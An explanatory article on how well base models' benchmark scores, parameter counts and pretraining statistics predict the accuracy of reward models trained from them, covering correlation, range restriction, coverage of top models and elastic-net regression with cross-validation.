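skill = family constant + b₁ log(size) + b₂ log(tokens) + b₃ log(size) × log(tokens)

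One model is then enough to estimate the constant for a new family. That constant includes the effects of everything other than model size and token count, such as data quality and post-training.

The reward-model results show why such a constant is necessary. Google's Gemma 2 2B and the older Gemma 1.1 2B are about the same size. Google trained the newer model on 2 trillion tokens and the older one on 6 trillion, yet the reward model built on the newer one scored 78.0, compared with 65.2 for the one built on the older. Across all 40 base models, the number of training tokens correlates with the overall RewardBench score at only 0.23, which isn't significant.

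### How many abilities are there?

Later studies confirm that the first component is large but differ on how many others matter. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 4,395 models on 19 reasoning tasks from the BIG-Bench Hard collection. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on ten benchmarks. Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, used 60 models and 44 benchmarks.

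| Study | Models | Benchmarks or tasks | Share of variance in the first component | Number of abilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | about 80% | 3 |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 19 | at least 73% | 5 |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% | 1 |
| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | not given | 8 |

The number of abilities a study finds depends partly on its rule for counting them. The three studies that found one or five used parallel analysis, which keeps a component only if it explains more variance than the corresponding component in random data. Zhu reports that Maimon and colleagues used looser rules. The choice of tests also matters, since 44 varied benchmarks can reveal distinctions that ten similar ones can't. The two studies that found a single ability both used scores from the testing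 firm Artificial Analysis, so they aren't fully independent.

Even when the statistical rule finds only one ability, the smaller components can be useful for prediction. Zhu hid each of four benchmarks on professional and agentic work in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A plain average of the eleven explained 77% of the variance, while three separate components explained 81%. The improvement appeared with the linear methods, which predicted best, but not with methods based on decision trees.

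*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. It gave each model a single capability number, which predicted the model's benchmark scores well overall. The paper also cites an analysis of nearly the same data that found a second component, with models at one end good at coding but weak at vision and mathematics. Such specialisation would help explain why Qwen's reward models stood out on the math part of RewardBench 2.

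All of this makes the correlation with reward-model accuracy much less surprising. A base model that encodes facts, instructions and arguments well enough to do well on most benchmarks is also a better starting point for training a reward model. Scores on different reward-model tests tend to correlate too. Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between RewardBench and RewardBench 2 scores across 17 of their reward models.

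The components don't prove this account, however, because they describe the base models' benchmark scores and contain no information about reward models. Ruan and colleagues matched their components to clear subjects, but Ahrabian and colleagues could do this for only one of their five, the fourth, which was related to mathematics and coding. So we can say that a few broad abilities lie behind most benchmark scores, but not exactly which of them a good reward model needs.

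### Does model size explain the relation?

A simpler explanation is that model size drives both scores. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase with age. Similarly, larger models may do better on benchmarks and also make better reward models, even if benchmark scores add no information about a model beyond its size.

The published results make this a serious possibility. The overall RewardBench score correlates with the logarithm of the parameter count at 0.79, about as strongly as it does with the more predictive benchmarks. The largest base model has about twenty times as many parameters as the smallest, a wide enough range for an effect of size to be visible.

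Partial correlation estimates how much of a relation remains after removing the straight-line effect of a third quantity. Write BA for the correlation between benchmark and reward-model accuracy, BS for that between benchmark and size, and AS for that between accuracy and size. The formula is

partial correlation = (BA − BS × AS) / √((1 − BS²) × (1 − AS²))

Suppose BA is 0.8 and the other two correlations are 0.7. The numerator is 0.8 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.31. Both terms under the square root are 1 − 0.7² = 0.51, so the denominator is also 0.51, and the partial correlation is about 0.61. Size would then explain part of the relation between the two scores, but a substantial part would remain. If size were the only link between them, BA would be 0.49 and the partial correlation would be zero.

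We can bring the example closer to the real data by setting AS to the measured 0.79. The result then depends on how closely the benchmark itself follows size:

| Correlation between benchmark and size | Partial correlation between benchmark and accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.76 |
| 0.6 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.46 |
| 0.9 | 0.33 |

Other studies suggest the middle rows are the most realistic. Zhu reports that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a correlation of about 0.6 between parameter count and general ability across 591 models. Kearns's figures imply about 0.69 for the main factor, which is similar to a first component. But both studies used other models and benchmarks, so the table only gives a plausible range. An exact answer would need the benchmark scores of the 40 base models.

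Kearns also tested how much of the correlation between tasks comes from model size. The average Spearman correlation between the 19 tasks was 0.64. When Kearns fitted a curve relating each task's scores to model size and subtracted it, the average fell to 0.48, so size accounted for only part of the correlation.

Kearns nevertheless concludes that the general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. The evidence doesn't seem strong enough for that, since size accounts for only 47% of the variation in the factor. The rest may reflect better data or training methods, which can also improve a reward model.

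Progress over time is one such influence. Developers of the newest commercial models rarely publish parameter counts, so Zhu used release dates. The release date explained about half of the variation in the main factor. Removing its effect lowered that factor's share of the common variance from 74.5% to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5 to 33 points. Newer models usually combine several improvements, and their effects can't be separated using release dates alone.

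The same pattern appears among the base models used for reward modelling. Reward-model scores rose by 11 points over three generations of Qwen models, all with about 7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the rise. Across all 40 models, size and the number of training tokens together account for about 67% of the variance in RewardBench scores. The remaining third must come from other differences between the models, or from chance.

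For a developer, parameter count is therefore the baseline a benchmark has to beat. It is free, appears in most models' names and explains about 62% of the variance in reward-model accuracy on its own. If a benchmark correlates at 0.8 with reward-model accuracy and at 0.7 with size, adding it to parameter count raises the explained variance to about 74%. That gain of about 12 percentage points is useful, but it is much smaller than the 64% the benchmark explains on its own, and it is all the benchmark contributes when candidates are the same size.

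## Does a high correlation find the best base model?

A benchmark that correlates at 0.8 with reward-model accuracy can help rule out weak base models, but often fails to identify the best one. If both measures were normally distributed across 40 candidates, the candidate with the top benchmark score would make the best reward model only about a third of the time. The odds are worse when the candidates are similar in ability, because the correlation is weaker among them.

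### Coverage of the top models

Ahrabian and colleagues measured this problem with top-k coverage, the share of the k truly best base models that are also among the k best by benchmark score:

coverage at k = (number of models in both top-k lists) / k

Suppose a developer has five candidates:

| Base model | Benchmark score | Reward-model accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 88 |
| B | 63 | 86 |
| C | 74 | 84 |
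| D | 66 | 78 |
| E | 50 | 70 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.80. But C has the top benchmark score and makes only the third-best reward model, so coverage at k = 1 is 0. At k = 2, the top two models by benchmark score are C and A, but the two that make the best reward models are A and B, so coverage is 1/2. Coverage rises to 2/3 at k = 3 and to 1 at k = 4.

For their 40 base models, Ahrabian and colleagues set aside every benchmark with coverage below 0.4 at k = 5 or below 0.7 at k = 10. The first threshold is lenient, since a benchmark could meet it with only two of the true top five models in its own top five. (Five models picked at random would include about 0.6 of a model from the true top five on average.) ANLI had the best coverage of the benchmarks that passed. Even so, the team concluded that low coverage near the top limits the use of single benchmarks for choosing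 a base model.

Coverage rose roughly with the logarithm of k, so each doubling of k added a similar amount. Part of that rise is automatic, because any two lists of 30 models out of 40 must share at least 20. The next table shows the expected coverage for random picks and for a benchmark that correlates at 0.8, assuming normally distributed scores. The values are approximate for a set as small as 40 models.

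| k (out of 40) | Random picks | Correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.13 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.68 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 30 | 0.75 | 0.89 |

With a correlation of 0.8, we should therefore expect low coverage at the top, about three of the best five models. Even a correlation of 0.9 would raise coverage at k = 5 only to about 0.7.

Coverage is a harsh measure, though, because it treats every miss alike. Under regression training, the fifth-best of the 40 reward models scored 84.2 on RewardBench, the sixth 83.5 and the last 53.9. Replacing the fifth model with either the sixth or the last lowers a top-five list's coverage by 0.2, even though the sixth is almost as accurate as the fifth. A developer who will train every model on the list cares about the best one. A list whose only top-five models are the second and fourth has a coverage of 0.4 but contains a reward model that scores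 86.5, only 1.6 points below the maximum.

The true ranking is also uncertain near the top. The models in fourth to seventh place are within 1.1 points of one another, and a RewardBench score in this range has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so a second test of the same kind might well order them differently. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) found such reversals among language models on MathArena, a mathematics test. It split the saved answers into halves and looked at pairs of models that both scored at least 95% on the first half and differed by one correct answer. The second half reversed the order of 8 of the 32 pairs, so no single predicted ranking could have matched both halves.

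### The chance of choosing the better of two

It is simpler to ask how often the candidate with the higher benchmark score makes the better reward model. *DataDecide* (2025) used small experiments to choose between sets of pretraining data, and it defines "decision accuracy" as the share of pairs that a prediction orders correctly.

For normally distributed scores, we can calculate this share from the correlation. Take two models at random and subtract the second model's scores from the first's, once for the benchmark and once for reward-model accuracy. Both differences average zero, and they have the same correlation r as the scores themselves. The benchmark gives the right choice when the differences have the same sign. Sheppard's theorem, which Xu, Hou and colleagues (2010) state in *Comparison of Spearman's rho and Kendall's tau*, gives the chance that both are positive:

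P(both positive) = 1/4 + arcsin(r) / 2π

The chance that both are negative is the same, so adding the two gives

P(right choice) = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = 0.8, arcsin(r) is 0.927 radians, so the chance that the benchmark picks the better of two models is 0.5 + 0.927 / 3.142, or about 80%. It picks the wrong one in about one pair in five. A correlation of 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.95 gives 90%. The confidence interval for the measured correlation, 0.65 to 0.89, corresponds to a chance of 73% to 85%.

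That 80% is an average over easy and hard pairs. A developer knows how far apart two candidates are on the benchmark and can use this to get a more specific estimate. If the gap is g standard deviations of the benchmark score, then

P(right choice) = Φ( r × g / √(2 × (1 − r²)) )

where Φ is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a given value. With r = 0.8, a gap of a quarter of a standard deviation gives only 59%. A gap of one standard deviation gives 83%, and a gap of two gives 97%.

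Predictions of benchmark scores also order models more reliably when the true gap is larger. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method that predicts a model's missing scores from its results on other benchmarks. It ordered 88.0% of pairs correctly when the true gap was at least two points, and 92.1% when it was at least five. Predicting reward-model accuracy is harder because the base model is trained further before that accuracy is measured.

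### Why the correlation shrinks among similar candidates

In the five-model example, the correlation of 0.80 depends heavily on model E, which is far behind on both scores. Without E, it drops to 0.16. A developer who had already ruled E out would get almost no help from the benchmark in choosing among the other four.

Statisticians call this range restriction, and researchers have long studied it in entrance exams. Universities can compare exam scores with later success only for the students they admitted. The correlation in that group is weaker than it would be among all applicants, which can make a useful exam look useless. *Correcting the predictive validity of a selection test* (Zimmermann, Klusmann and Hampe, 2017) quotes the psychologist Cyril Burt, who called it a "time-honoured fallacy" to judge an exam by how well it ranks the people already selected. For base models, it is more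 tempting to make the reverse error and expect a correlation measured across all 40 models to hold within a shortlist.

We can work out the size of the effect by dividing the variance in reward-model accuracy into two parts. At a correlation of 0.8, the benchmark accounts for 0.64 of the variance, and the other 0.36 is prediction error. Now keep only candidates whose benchmark scores have half the original spread. Variance depends on the square of the spread, so the part that follows the benchmark falls to a quarter, or 0.16. The error stays at 0.36. The benchmark now accounts for 0.16 out of 0.52, or 31%, and the correlation is the square root of 0.31, about 0.55. The general formula, with u for the remaining share of the spread, is

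restricted correlation = u × r / √(1 − r² + u² × r²)

This is the inverse of the psychologist Robert Thorndike's formula for recovering the full correlation from the restricted one. *A Missing Data Approach to Correct for Direct and Indirect Range Restrictions* (Pfaffel, Kollmayer and colleagues, 2016) gives Thorndike's formula. The table applies the inverse to a benchmark that correlates at 0.8 across all candidates.

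| Remaining spread of benchmark scores | Correlation | Chance of choosing the better of two |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 80% |
| 75% | 0.71 | 75% |
| 50% | 0.55 | 69% |
| 25% | 0.32 | 60% |

The formula assumes that the relation is a straight line and that prediction errors are equally large for strong and weak candidates. The second assumption may not hold for reward models. Across all 40 base models, a correlation of 0.8 implies a typical error of 4.9 points. But the RewardBench scores of the 21 models with over 6 billion parameters have a standard deviation of only 4.5 points, so errors among them are probably smaller than average. The correlation among larger models would then fall less than the table suggests, though a sample of 21 models is only weak evidence for this.

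Developers often narrow the candidates by size first, for instance because they can only afford to run a model of about 8 billion parameters. This also narrows the range of benchmark scores, since scores rise with size. If all candidates were the same size, the remaining correlation would be the partial correlation from the previous section. With plausible values, that was 0.56, almost the same as the correlation after halving the spread.

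Models of the same size also tend to have similar benchmark scores, so chance in the choice of questions has more effect on their ranking. *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025) tested whether a small sample of a benchmark's questions ranks models in the same order as the full set. It counted a comparison as reliable if the sample gave the same order at least 80% of the time. With 25 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, 51% of comparisons among instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters were unreliable. With 10 questions, none of the sampling methods tested correctly ordered models two points apart more than 65% of the time, while 500 randomly chosen questions did so over 90% of the time. The same caution applies to small full benchmarks such as HumanEval+, which has 164 problems.

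Selecting on a combination of benchmarks can distort correlations even more. Zimmermann and colleagues simulated 1,000 applicants whose test results and school grades were unrelated, and admitted the top fifth by the sum of the two. Among those admitted, test results and grades correlated at −0.71, because anyone with a low score on one needed a high score on the other. The correlation between test results and later success fell from 0.57 to 0.37. A developer who shortlists base models by their leaderboard average creates the same situation, because a shortlisted model that is weak at coding must be strong at something else.

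The choice of language models can even reverse a correlation. *BenchScope* (2026) compared scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, and MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. The scores correlated positively across 4,576 models, but in a subset of 188 models the Spearman correlation was −0.64, largely because the subset had a different mix of model sizes. A published correlation is therefore a useful guide only for candidates that vary in roughly the same way as the models used to calculate it.

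### A test on 50 models of the same size

The calculations above depend on assumptions about how scores are distributed. Zeng, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *Can Pre-training Indicators Reliably Predict Fine-tuning Outcomes of LLMs?*, tested directly whether early measurements can rank very similar models. They ranked ordinary fine-tuned models, not reward models, so their figures don't carry over directly. But in both cases the developer has to use a score from before training to predict which candidate will be better afterwards.

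The team continued pretraining a model with 1 billion parameters in 50 ways, each time on 100 billion tokens. Thirty-five variants combined seven training objectives with five learning rates. Some objectives trained the model to predict the next token, others to fill in missing stretches of text, and several mixed the two. The other 15 variants differed in the mix of text sources, the length of the documents, or whether each document was labeled with its source.

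The team then fine-tuned every variant on three kinds of task: commonsense reasoning, answering questions with the help of a retrieved document, and answering questions from memory. The results gave a true ranking of the variants for each kind of task. Fifty variants make 1,225 pairs, and the team counted how often each of five early measurements correctly predicted the better variant in a pair.

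Two of the measurements were forms of perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. The ordinary form tests prediction of the next token, and the other tests prediction of missing stretches of text. The other three measurements were few-shot scores, which measure how well a model does a task after seeing one or five worked examples in the prompt. The table gives the percentage of pairs in the right order, where guessing would give 50%.

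| Early measurement | Commonsense | With a document | From memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token perplexity | 33.2 | 38.0 | 35.4 |
| Missing-text perplexity | 70.3 | 62.2 | 60.9 |
| Few-shot, commonsense | 57.3 | 56.9 | 52.5 |
| Few-shot, with a document | 69.6 | 76.6 | 70.4 |
| Few-shot, from memory | 43.7 | 44.7 | 46.7 |
| Plain average of all five | 62.2 | 59.8 | 56.4 |

Next-token perplexity, the standard measure of progress in pretraining, did worse than guessing on all three tasks, probably because the variants were pretrained with different objectives. Those trained to fill in missing text were worse at predicting the next token but often performed better after fine-tuning. One of them had the worst next-token perplexity of all 50 (about 3.3, against 2.5 for the best) and one of the highest commonsense scores after fine-tuning. Perplexity does track quality as models grow larger,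 but these models were all the same size.

The best few-shot score ranked about 70–77% of pairs of models correctly, which corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.6 to 0.7 if scores are normally distributed. But a developer can't assume that the benchmark closest in subject to the target will rank candidates best. Few-shot scores for answering from memory predicted fine-tuned scores for answering from memory slightly worse than chance, while few-shot scores for answering with a document predicted them correctly in 70% of pairs.

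Zeng and colleagues also trained a classifier to combine the five measurements. For each of 20 random splits, they fitted it on pairs from 30 of the variants and tested it on pairs from the other 20. It was right in 75.3%, 72.7% and 75.3% of pairs on the three tasks, while the best few-shot score was right in 68.7%, 72.4% and 68.3% on the same splits. The combination gained about seven points on the first and third tasks and almost nothing on the second. When they trained the classifier on one task and tested it on another, it was still right in 71–73% of pairs, so what it had learned was not specific to one task.

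Accuracy depended strongly on how much the two variants differed in performance after fine-tuning. The team sorted the pairs into five equal groups by the size of this gap. The classifier and the few-shot score were right about half the time in the group with the smallest gaps, no better than guessing, and about 90% of the time in the group with the largest. The overall accuracy of around 75% is therefore a poor guide to most individual choices. Most of the correct predictions come from pairs in which one model is clearly better.

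The classifier was more useful for making a shortlist. Zeng and colleagues ranked the variants by how many pairwise comparisons each was predicted to win, and the actual best variant was always among the top seven or eight, depending on the task. How much training this would save depends on the size of the pool, which the paper doesn't specify for this test. Seven out of 50 would be a large saving, but seven out of the 20 held-out variants would leave over a third of the candidates to train.

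### Discarding weak candidates and ranking strong ones

A developer can use a benchmark to discard candidates that are unlikely to be best or to pick a winner from the rest. A correlation of 0.8 is much better suited to discarding candidates. The table shows estimates of where the truly best of 40 base models would rank on the benchmark, again assuming normally distributed scores. The second column uses the correlation that remains when the spread of benchmark scores is halved.

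| Position of the best base model by benchmark score | Correlation of 0.8 | Correlation of 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| First | about 1 in 3 | about 1 in 6 |
| In the top five | about 80% | about 50% |
| In the top half | about 99% | about 90% |

Discarding the lower-scoring half of a varied set of candidates would halve the training cost with almost no risk of losing the best base model. Cutting 40 candidates to five would save far more but lose the best one about 20% of the time. The same benchmark would be least reliable for choosing among those five.

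However, the benchmark is worth using even when it seldom identifies the best model, because the model with the top benchmark score is often not much worse. Under the same assumptions, picking that model gives, on average, a fraction r of the gain over a random pick that picking the best model would give. Among the 21 larger base models, the best reward model scored 7.7 points above the average. A correlation of 0.8 within that group would give an average gain of about 6.2 points, and a correlation of 0.55 would give about 4.2.

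In *DaMoC* (2025), which looked for quick ways to choose a model for specialist tasks, Llama 3.1 8B ranked eighth before fine-tuning and second afterwards, so a developer who kept only the top five before fine-tuning would have missed it. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) found that multiple-choice benchmarks such as MMLU correlate only weakly with how well base models do on open-ended tasks after further training.

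*Evaluating Agentic Capabilities Before Post-Training* (2026) reports that four pretrained-only checkpoints kept the same order on 500 software problems after identical fine-tuning on 70,000 examples. Two unrelated rankings of four models would match completely one time in 24, and the paper treats the result only as a consistency check.

When several benchmarks are available, the one that best separates the candidates is likely to be the most useful. *Signal and Noise* (2025) compared how far a benchmark spreads different models apart (the signal) with how much one model's score fluctuates between the last few checkpoints of its training (the noise). It used small models trained on 25 datasets to predict which dataset would be best for a larger model. The accuracy of these predictions was not related to signal or noise alone, but it correlated with their ratio at 0.79. For a shortlist of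 similar base models, this favours a benchmark on which their scores differ by clearly more than chance, even if another benchmark has a slightly higher correlation across all models.

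## Does combining several benchmarks predict better?

Combining several benchmarks probably predicts reward-model accuracy better than any single one, but the published evidence doesn't show by how much on new models. Ahrabian and colleagues combined four benchmarks with model size and reported 18% higher coverage near the top of the ranking. They appear to have measured this on the same 40 models they used to fit the combination, which would give it an unfair advantage over single benchmarks.

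Combining several benchmarks should improve prediction somewhat. Base models differ in which parts of RewardBench they do well on, and a coding benchmark predicts weakness on safety poorly, so adding a safety benchmark should help. Zeng and colleagues also tested a learned combination on held-out models, and it clearly beat the best single measurement on two of three tasks.

### How elastic net chooses the weights

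A linear regression predicts a reward model's accuracy from a weighted sum of features, which here are the base model's benchmark scores, parameter count and number of pretraining tokens:

predicted accuracy = w₀ + w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + …

The simplest method, least squares, picks the weights that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors. With 33 benchmarks and two training statistics, it would have to fit 35 weights and a constant to only 40 models. It could get close to all 40 scores, for example by giving a large positive weight to one benchmark and a large negative weight to a very similar one, but such weights would predict a new model's score badly.

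Elastic net, which Zou and Hastie (2005) introduced in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*, adds two penalties for large weights. The version in a widely used Python library, scikit-learn's *ElasticNet*, minimises

½ × average squared error + α × m × (sum of |w|) + ½ × α × (1 − m) × (sum of w²)

Here α sets the strength of the penalties and m, between 0 and 1, sets the mix. The penalty uses only the absolute values of the weights at m = 1 and only their squares at m = 0. Analysts usually rescale all features to the same spread first, because otherwise the penalties would depend on the features' units.

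Unlike the squared penalty, the absolute penalty can make a weight exactly zero. The squared penalty on a small weight is tiny (0.01² is only 0.0001), so even a nearly useless feature keeps a little weight. The absolute penalty grows by the same amount per unit of weight, starting from zero. If a small step away from zero reduces the error by less than it adds to the penalty, the best weight is zero and the feature drops out of the model.

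When the features are rescaled and don't correlate with one another, elastic net takes each least-squares weight, subtracts α × m from its size, sets the result to zero if it is negative, and divides by 1 + α × (1 − m). The table shows the results for α = 0.1.

| Least-squares weight | Squared penalty only (m = 0) | Equal mix (m = 0.5) | Absolute penalty only (m = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
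| 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0 |
| 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |

The squared penalty is also useful because real benchmarks correlate, often strongly. Suppose two benchmarks give identical scores and should have a combined weight of 0.6. The absolute penalty is the same whether one gets 0.6 and the other nothing, or each gets 0.3, so the choice between them is arbitrary. The squares add up to 0.36 in the first case and 0.18 in the second, so the squared penalty leads to an even split. Zou and Hastie proved that the more strongly two features correlate, the closer their weights must be, provided both weights have the same sign.

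### Setting the penalties by cross-validation

The strength and mix of the penalties have to come from somewhere. If we chose them to minimise the error on the 40 models used for fitting, the answer would always be the weakest penalty available. Ten-fold cross-validation avoids this by judging each setting on models left out of the fitting:

1. Divide the 40 models at random into ten groups of four.
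2. Leave out one group and fit the weights on the other 36 models.
3. Predict the accuracy of the four models left out and record the errors.
4. Repeat until each group has been left out once, then average the errors.

Ahrabian and colleagues searched four values of α, from 0.0001 to 0.1, and five values of m, from 0 to 1. They also tried polynomials of degree one, two and three, where the higher degrees add powers of the features so that the regression can fit curves. They fitted each of the 60 combinations ten times, for a total of 600 small regressions, and then used the best combination to fit a final regression on all 40 models.

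### The five features that remained

Only five features kept a nonzero weight in the final regression: the coding benchmarks MBPP+ and HumanEval+ (both made up of short Python problems), the safety benchmark ToxiGen, the instruction-following benchmark IFEval, and the number of parameters. The mix of penalties must have included the absolute penalty, since the squared penalty alone would have left every feature with some weight.

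The team points out that the selection resembles the make-up of RewardBench. The coding benchmarks match Reasoning, where 69% of the items test whether code is correct. ToxiGen matches Safety, and IFEval and size match Chat and Chat Hard less exactly. This explanation is plausible, but it was made after the fact, and with 33 benchmarks to choose from, many other sets of five would have had an equally plausible one.

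ANLI, the best single benchmark, isn't among the five features. A regression weight reflects what a feature adds to the others, and ANLI may mostly measure general ability, which the four benchmarks and size already capture together.

However, when many benchmarks carry nearly the same information, replacing a few of the 40 models could change which features are kept, so these five are not necessarily the ones that matter. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* compared methods for choosing a small set of benchmarks to predict the rest. On the dataset with too little data to estimate the correlations well, no method did significantly better than choosing at random.

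### What the 18% gain means

Ahrabian and colleagues measured coverage, the overlap between the top of the regression's ranking and the top of the true ranking, for lists of five to ten models. The regression's coverage was on average 18% higher than that of the benchmark with the highest correlation. They don't specify whether this means 18 percentage points or a relative increase. A relative increase would be about 11 or 12 points if the single benchmark's coverage was around 0.64.

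In either case, the gain amounts to about one more correct model per list. One more correct model would raise coverage by 20 points on a list of five and by 10 points on a list of ten, or 14 points on average over the six lengths. The six results are also far from independent, because the longer lists include every model on the list of five. A single strong base model that the regression ranks correctly and the benchmark doesn't could therefore produce most of the gain.

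The larger problem is that the regression's weights were fitted to the reward-model scores of all 40 models, and the regression was then tested on how well it ranked those same 40 models. A single benchmark has no weights to fit. It gets a small advantage from being the best of 33, but the regression gets a much larger one because both its features and their weights can be chosen to fit the scores.

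Medical statisticians know this mistake well from studies that predict disease from thousands of genes in a few dozen patients. *Diagnostic and prognostic prediction using gene expression profiles in high-dimensional microarray data* calls the result a "resubstitution" estimate and describes it as commonly used but invalid.

### How far 40 models can mislead a regression

A regression overfits when its weights capture chance patterns in the data as well as real relations. We can calculate how much chance alone would contribute. If a least-squares regression uses p features that have nothing to do with the outcome, the share of variance it appears to explain in n models is, on average,

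p / (n − 1)

Five useless features chosen in advance would appear to explain 5/39, or 13%, of the variance among 40 models. A set of 35 useless features would appear to explain 90%, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.95 between predicted and actual scores. The best five of those 35, picked after seeing the data, would appear to explain roughly 50%.

Adding the squares and cubes of the 35 features makes the problem worse, because it raises the number of terms to 105. A full polynomial of degree three, which also includes products of different features, has 8,435 terms. With more terms than models, least squares could reproduce all 40 scores exactly even if they were random numbers.

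The risk is much smaller than these figures suggest, because the penalties keep the weights small and the benchmarks overlap so much that there are fewer independent patterns to fit. Having more features than models doesn't necessarily ruin a prediction either. Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression*, predicted models' full benchmark scores from their answers to 5% of the questions. Trained on only 30 models, regressions with a squared penalty predicted new models' scores more accurately than earlier methods did. That task is easier, though, because the selected questions are part of the score.

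Prediction errors show the likely gain from combining benchmarks better than coverage does. Ahrabian and colleagues report a mean absolute error of 3.2% for the five features, presumably in RewardBench points. A single benchmark with a correlation of 0.8 would miss by about 3.9 points on average, so the combination seems to reduce the average error by 0.7 points.

If both errors were measured on the models used for fitting, we should expect larger errors on new models. A standard approximation multiplies the error by √((n + q) / (n − q)), where n is the number of models and q is the number of fitted values, including the constant. With 40 models, the error rises from 3.2 to 3.7 points for the five-feature regression and from 3.9 to 4.1 for the single benchmark. The regression's advantage therefore falls from 0.7 to about 0.4 points. The penalties would reduce this correction, but the search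 through 35 features would increase it.

### Testing the regression on new models

The ordinary cross-validation error of the best setting isn't a fair test either, because the search picked that setting for its low error, and among 60 settings some will do well partly by luck. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this effect with simulated data that also had 40 cases. Each case belonged to one of two classes and had 6,000 features of pure noise, so the true error was 50%. When they tuned one parameter by ten-fold cross-validation, the best value had an average cross-validation error of 37.8%. In 18.5% of the simulations, that error was below 30%.

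Nested cross-validation removes most of this bias. It leaves out some cases, repeats the entire search on the rest, and only then predicts the cases left out. In Varma and Simon's simulation, it gave an average error of 54.2%, which is slightly too high because each fit used 39 cases instead of 40.

For reward models, this would mean leaving out a different four base models in each round and using the other 36 to choose the penalties, features and weights. After ten rounds, every model would have a prediction from a regression that didn't use its score, and those predictions could be ranked to calculate coverage. For a fair comparison, the single benchmark should also be chosen using only the 36 models in each round. The test would require about 6,000 small regressions, which an ordinary computer can run in minutes, and no new reward models would have to be trained.

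Cawley and Talbot (2010) show in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* why the entire search must be repeated. They found that overfitting the settings can change results as much as switching learning methods, which matters here because the gain in question is small.

Random groups would still put close relatives, such as the three versions of Tulu 3 8B, in both the fitting and test data. A stricter test leaves out one family at a time. Families should be grouped by descent and not just by publisher, so the Allen Institute's Tulu models belong with Meta's Llama models. The groups would vary widely in size, from Alibaba's 11 models to Stability AI's one.

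Tests of other predictors suggest that a new model family is easier to predict when it performs like models already in the data. *ModelLens* (2026), which recommends language models for a given task, left whole families out of its training data. Several measures of how well it ranked the top ten models stayed within five percentage points of the results with those families included. The loss was almost zero for the Yi and Granite families, whose performance resembled that of models still in the data, but larger for some other families. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* found that a model's benchmark scores are easier to predict when the data include another model whose scores correlate strongly with its own.

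The same paper found that predictions improve when the data include models released shortly before the target model. Developers will use a regression on models newer than any it was fitted to, so it should also be tested by fitting it to older models and predicting newer ones. Of the 40 base models, 25 came out by August 2024 and 15 later.

With the published scores, we can run this test for model size alone. A straight line fitted to the 25 earlier models, using the logarithm of the parameter count, misses their RewardBench scores by 3.6 points on average. It misses the 15 later models' scores by 4.5 points on average, and almost all of those predictions are too low because newer models tend to make better reward models for their size. The prediction for Qwen2.5 1.5B is 10.7 points too low. The largest error is an overestimate of 14.5 points for Falcon3 1B, whose publisher has no models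 in the earlier group.

Benchmark scores might correct some of these errors, since better training should raise both the scores and the reward model's accuracy. They could also add new ones. If developers increasingly train models for popular benchmarks, a given HumanEval+ score will mean less for a later model than for an earlier one.

### Estimating what the base model read in pretraining

Two base models of equal size may have learned from very different mixtures of code, books and web pages. Publishers rarely disclose these mixtures, so Ahrabian and colleagues tried to estimate them from how well each model predicts text from different sources. They took a million documents from SlimPajama, an open collection of pretraining text, with 200,000 each from GitHub, books, scientific papers, Wikipedia and StackExchange. For each document, they calculated

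score = average of ln(probability the model gave to each token)

If a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the score is the average of their natural logarithms (−0.69, −1.39 and −2.08), which is −1.39. With probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, it is −2.30. A higher score may mean that the model saw the document, or many like it, during pretraining. The team used only the first 2,048 tokens of each document, partly to save computation, since some books have over 170,000 tokens. Averaging the scores within each source gives five new features.

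Adding more benchmarks to the original five reduced the mean absolute error from 3.2% to 1.7%. This would be a large improvement if it held for new models, but the paper doesn't say whether the error was measured on models left out of the fitting.

The team could calculate the scores for only some of the models, and an extra feature can reduce the error more by chance when there are fewer models. In a least-squares regression, five useless features added to the original five would reduce an error of 3.2 points to about 3.0 with 40 models, 2.6 with 20 and 1.7 with 13. Penalties would make these reductions smaller.

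The features may also work partly as family labels. To save computation, the team calculated the scores for the largest member of a family and reused them for any smaller member trained on the same number of tokens. The four Qwen2.5 models, for example, would have identical values on all five features. These values can't help rank the four models, but they let the regression raise or lower its predictions for all of them together. With five such features and only a few families, the regression could closely match each family's average even if the scores contained no information about pretraining data.

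Even without this reuse, the scores depend on more than the data mixture. Stronger models predict most kinds of text better, and models that divide text into longer tokens tend to give each token a lower probability. Both differences can distinguish model families. The most useful test would therefore leave out whole families, because a value that only identifies Qwen2.5 doesn't help predict performance for a family missing from the data.

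## Does the prediction hold when the reward model is trained differently?

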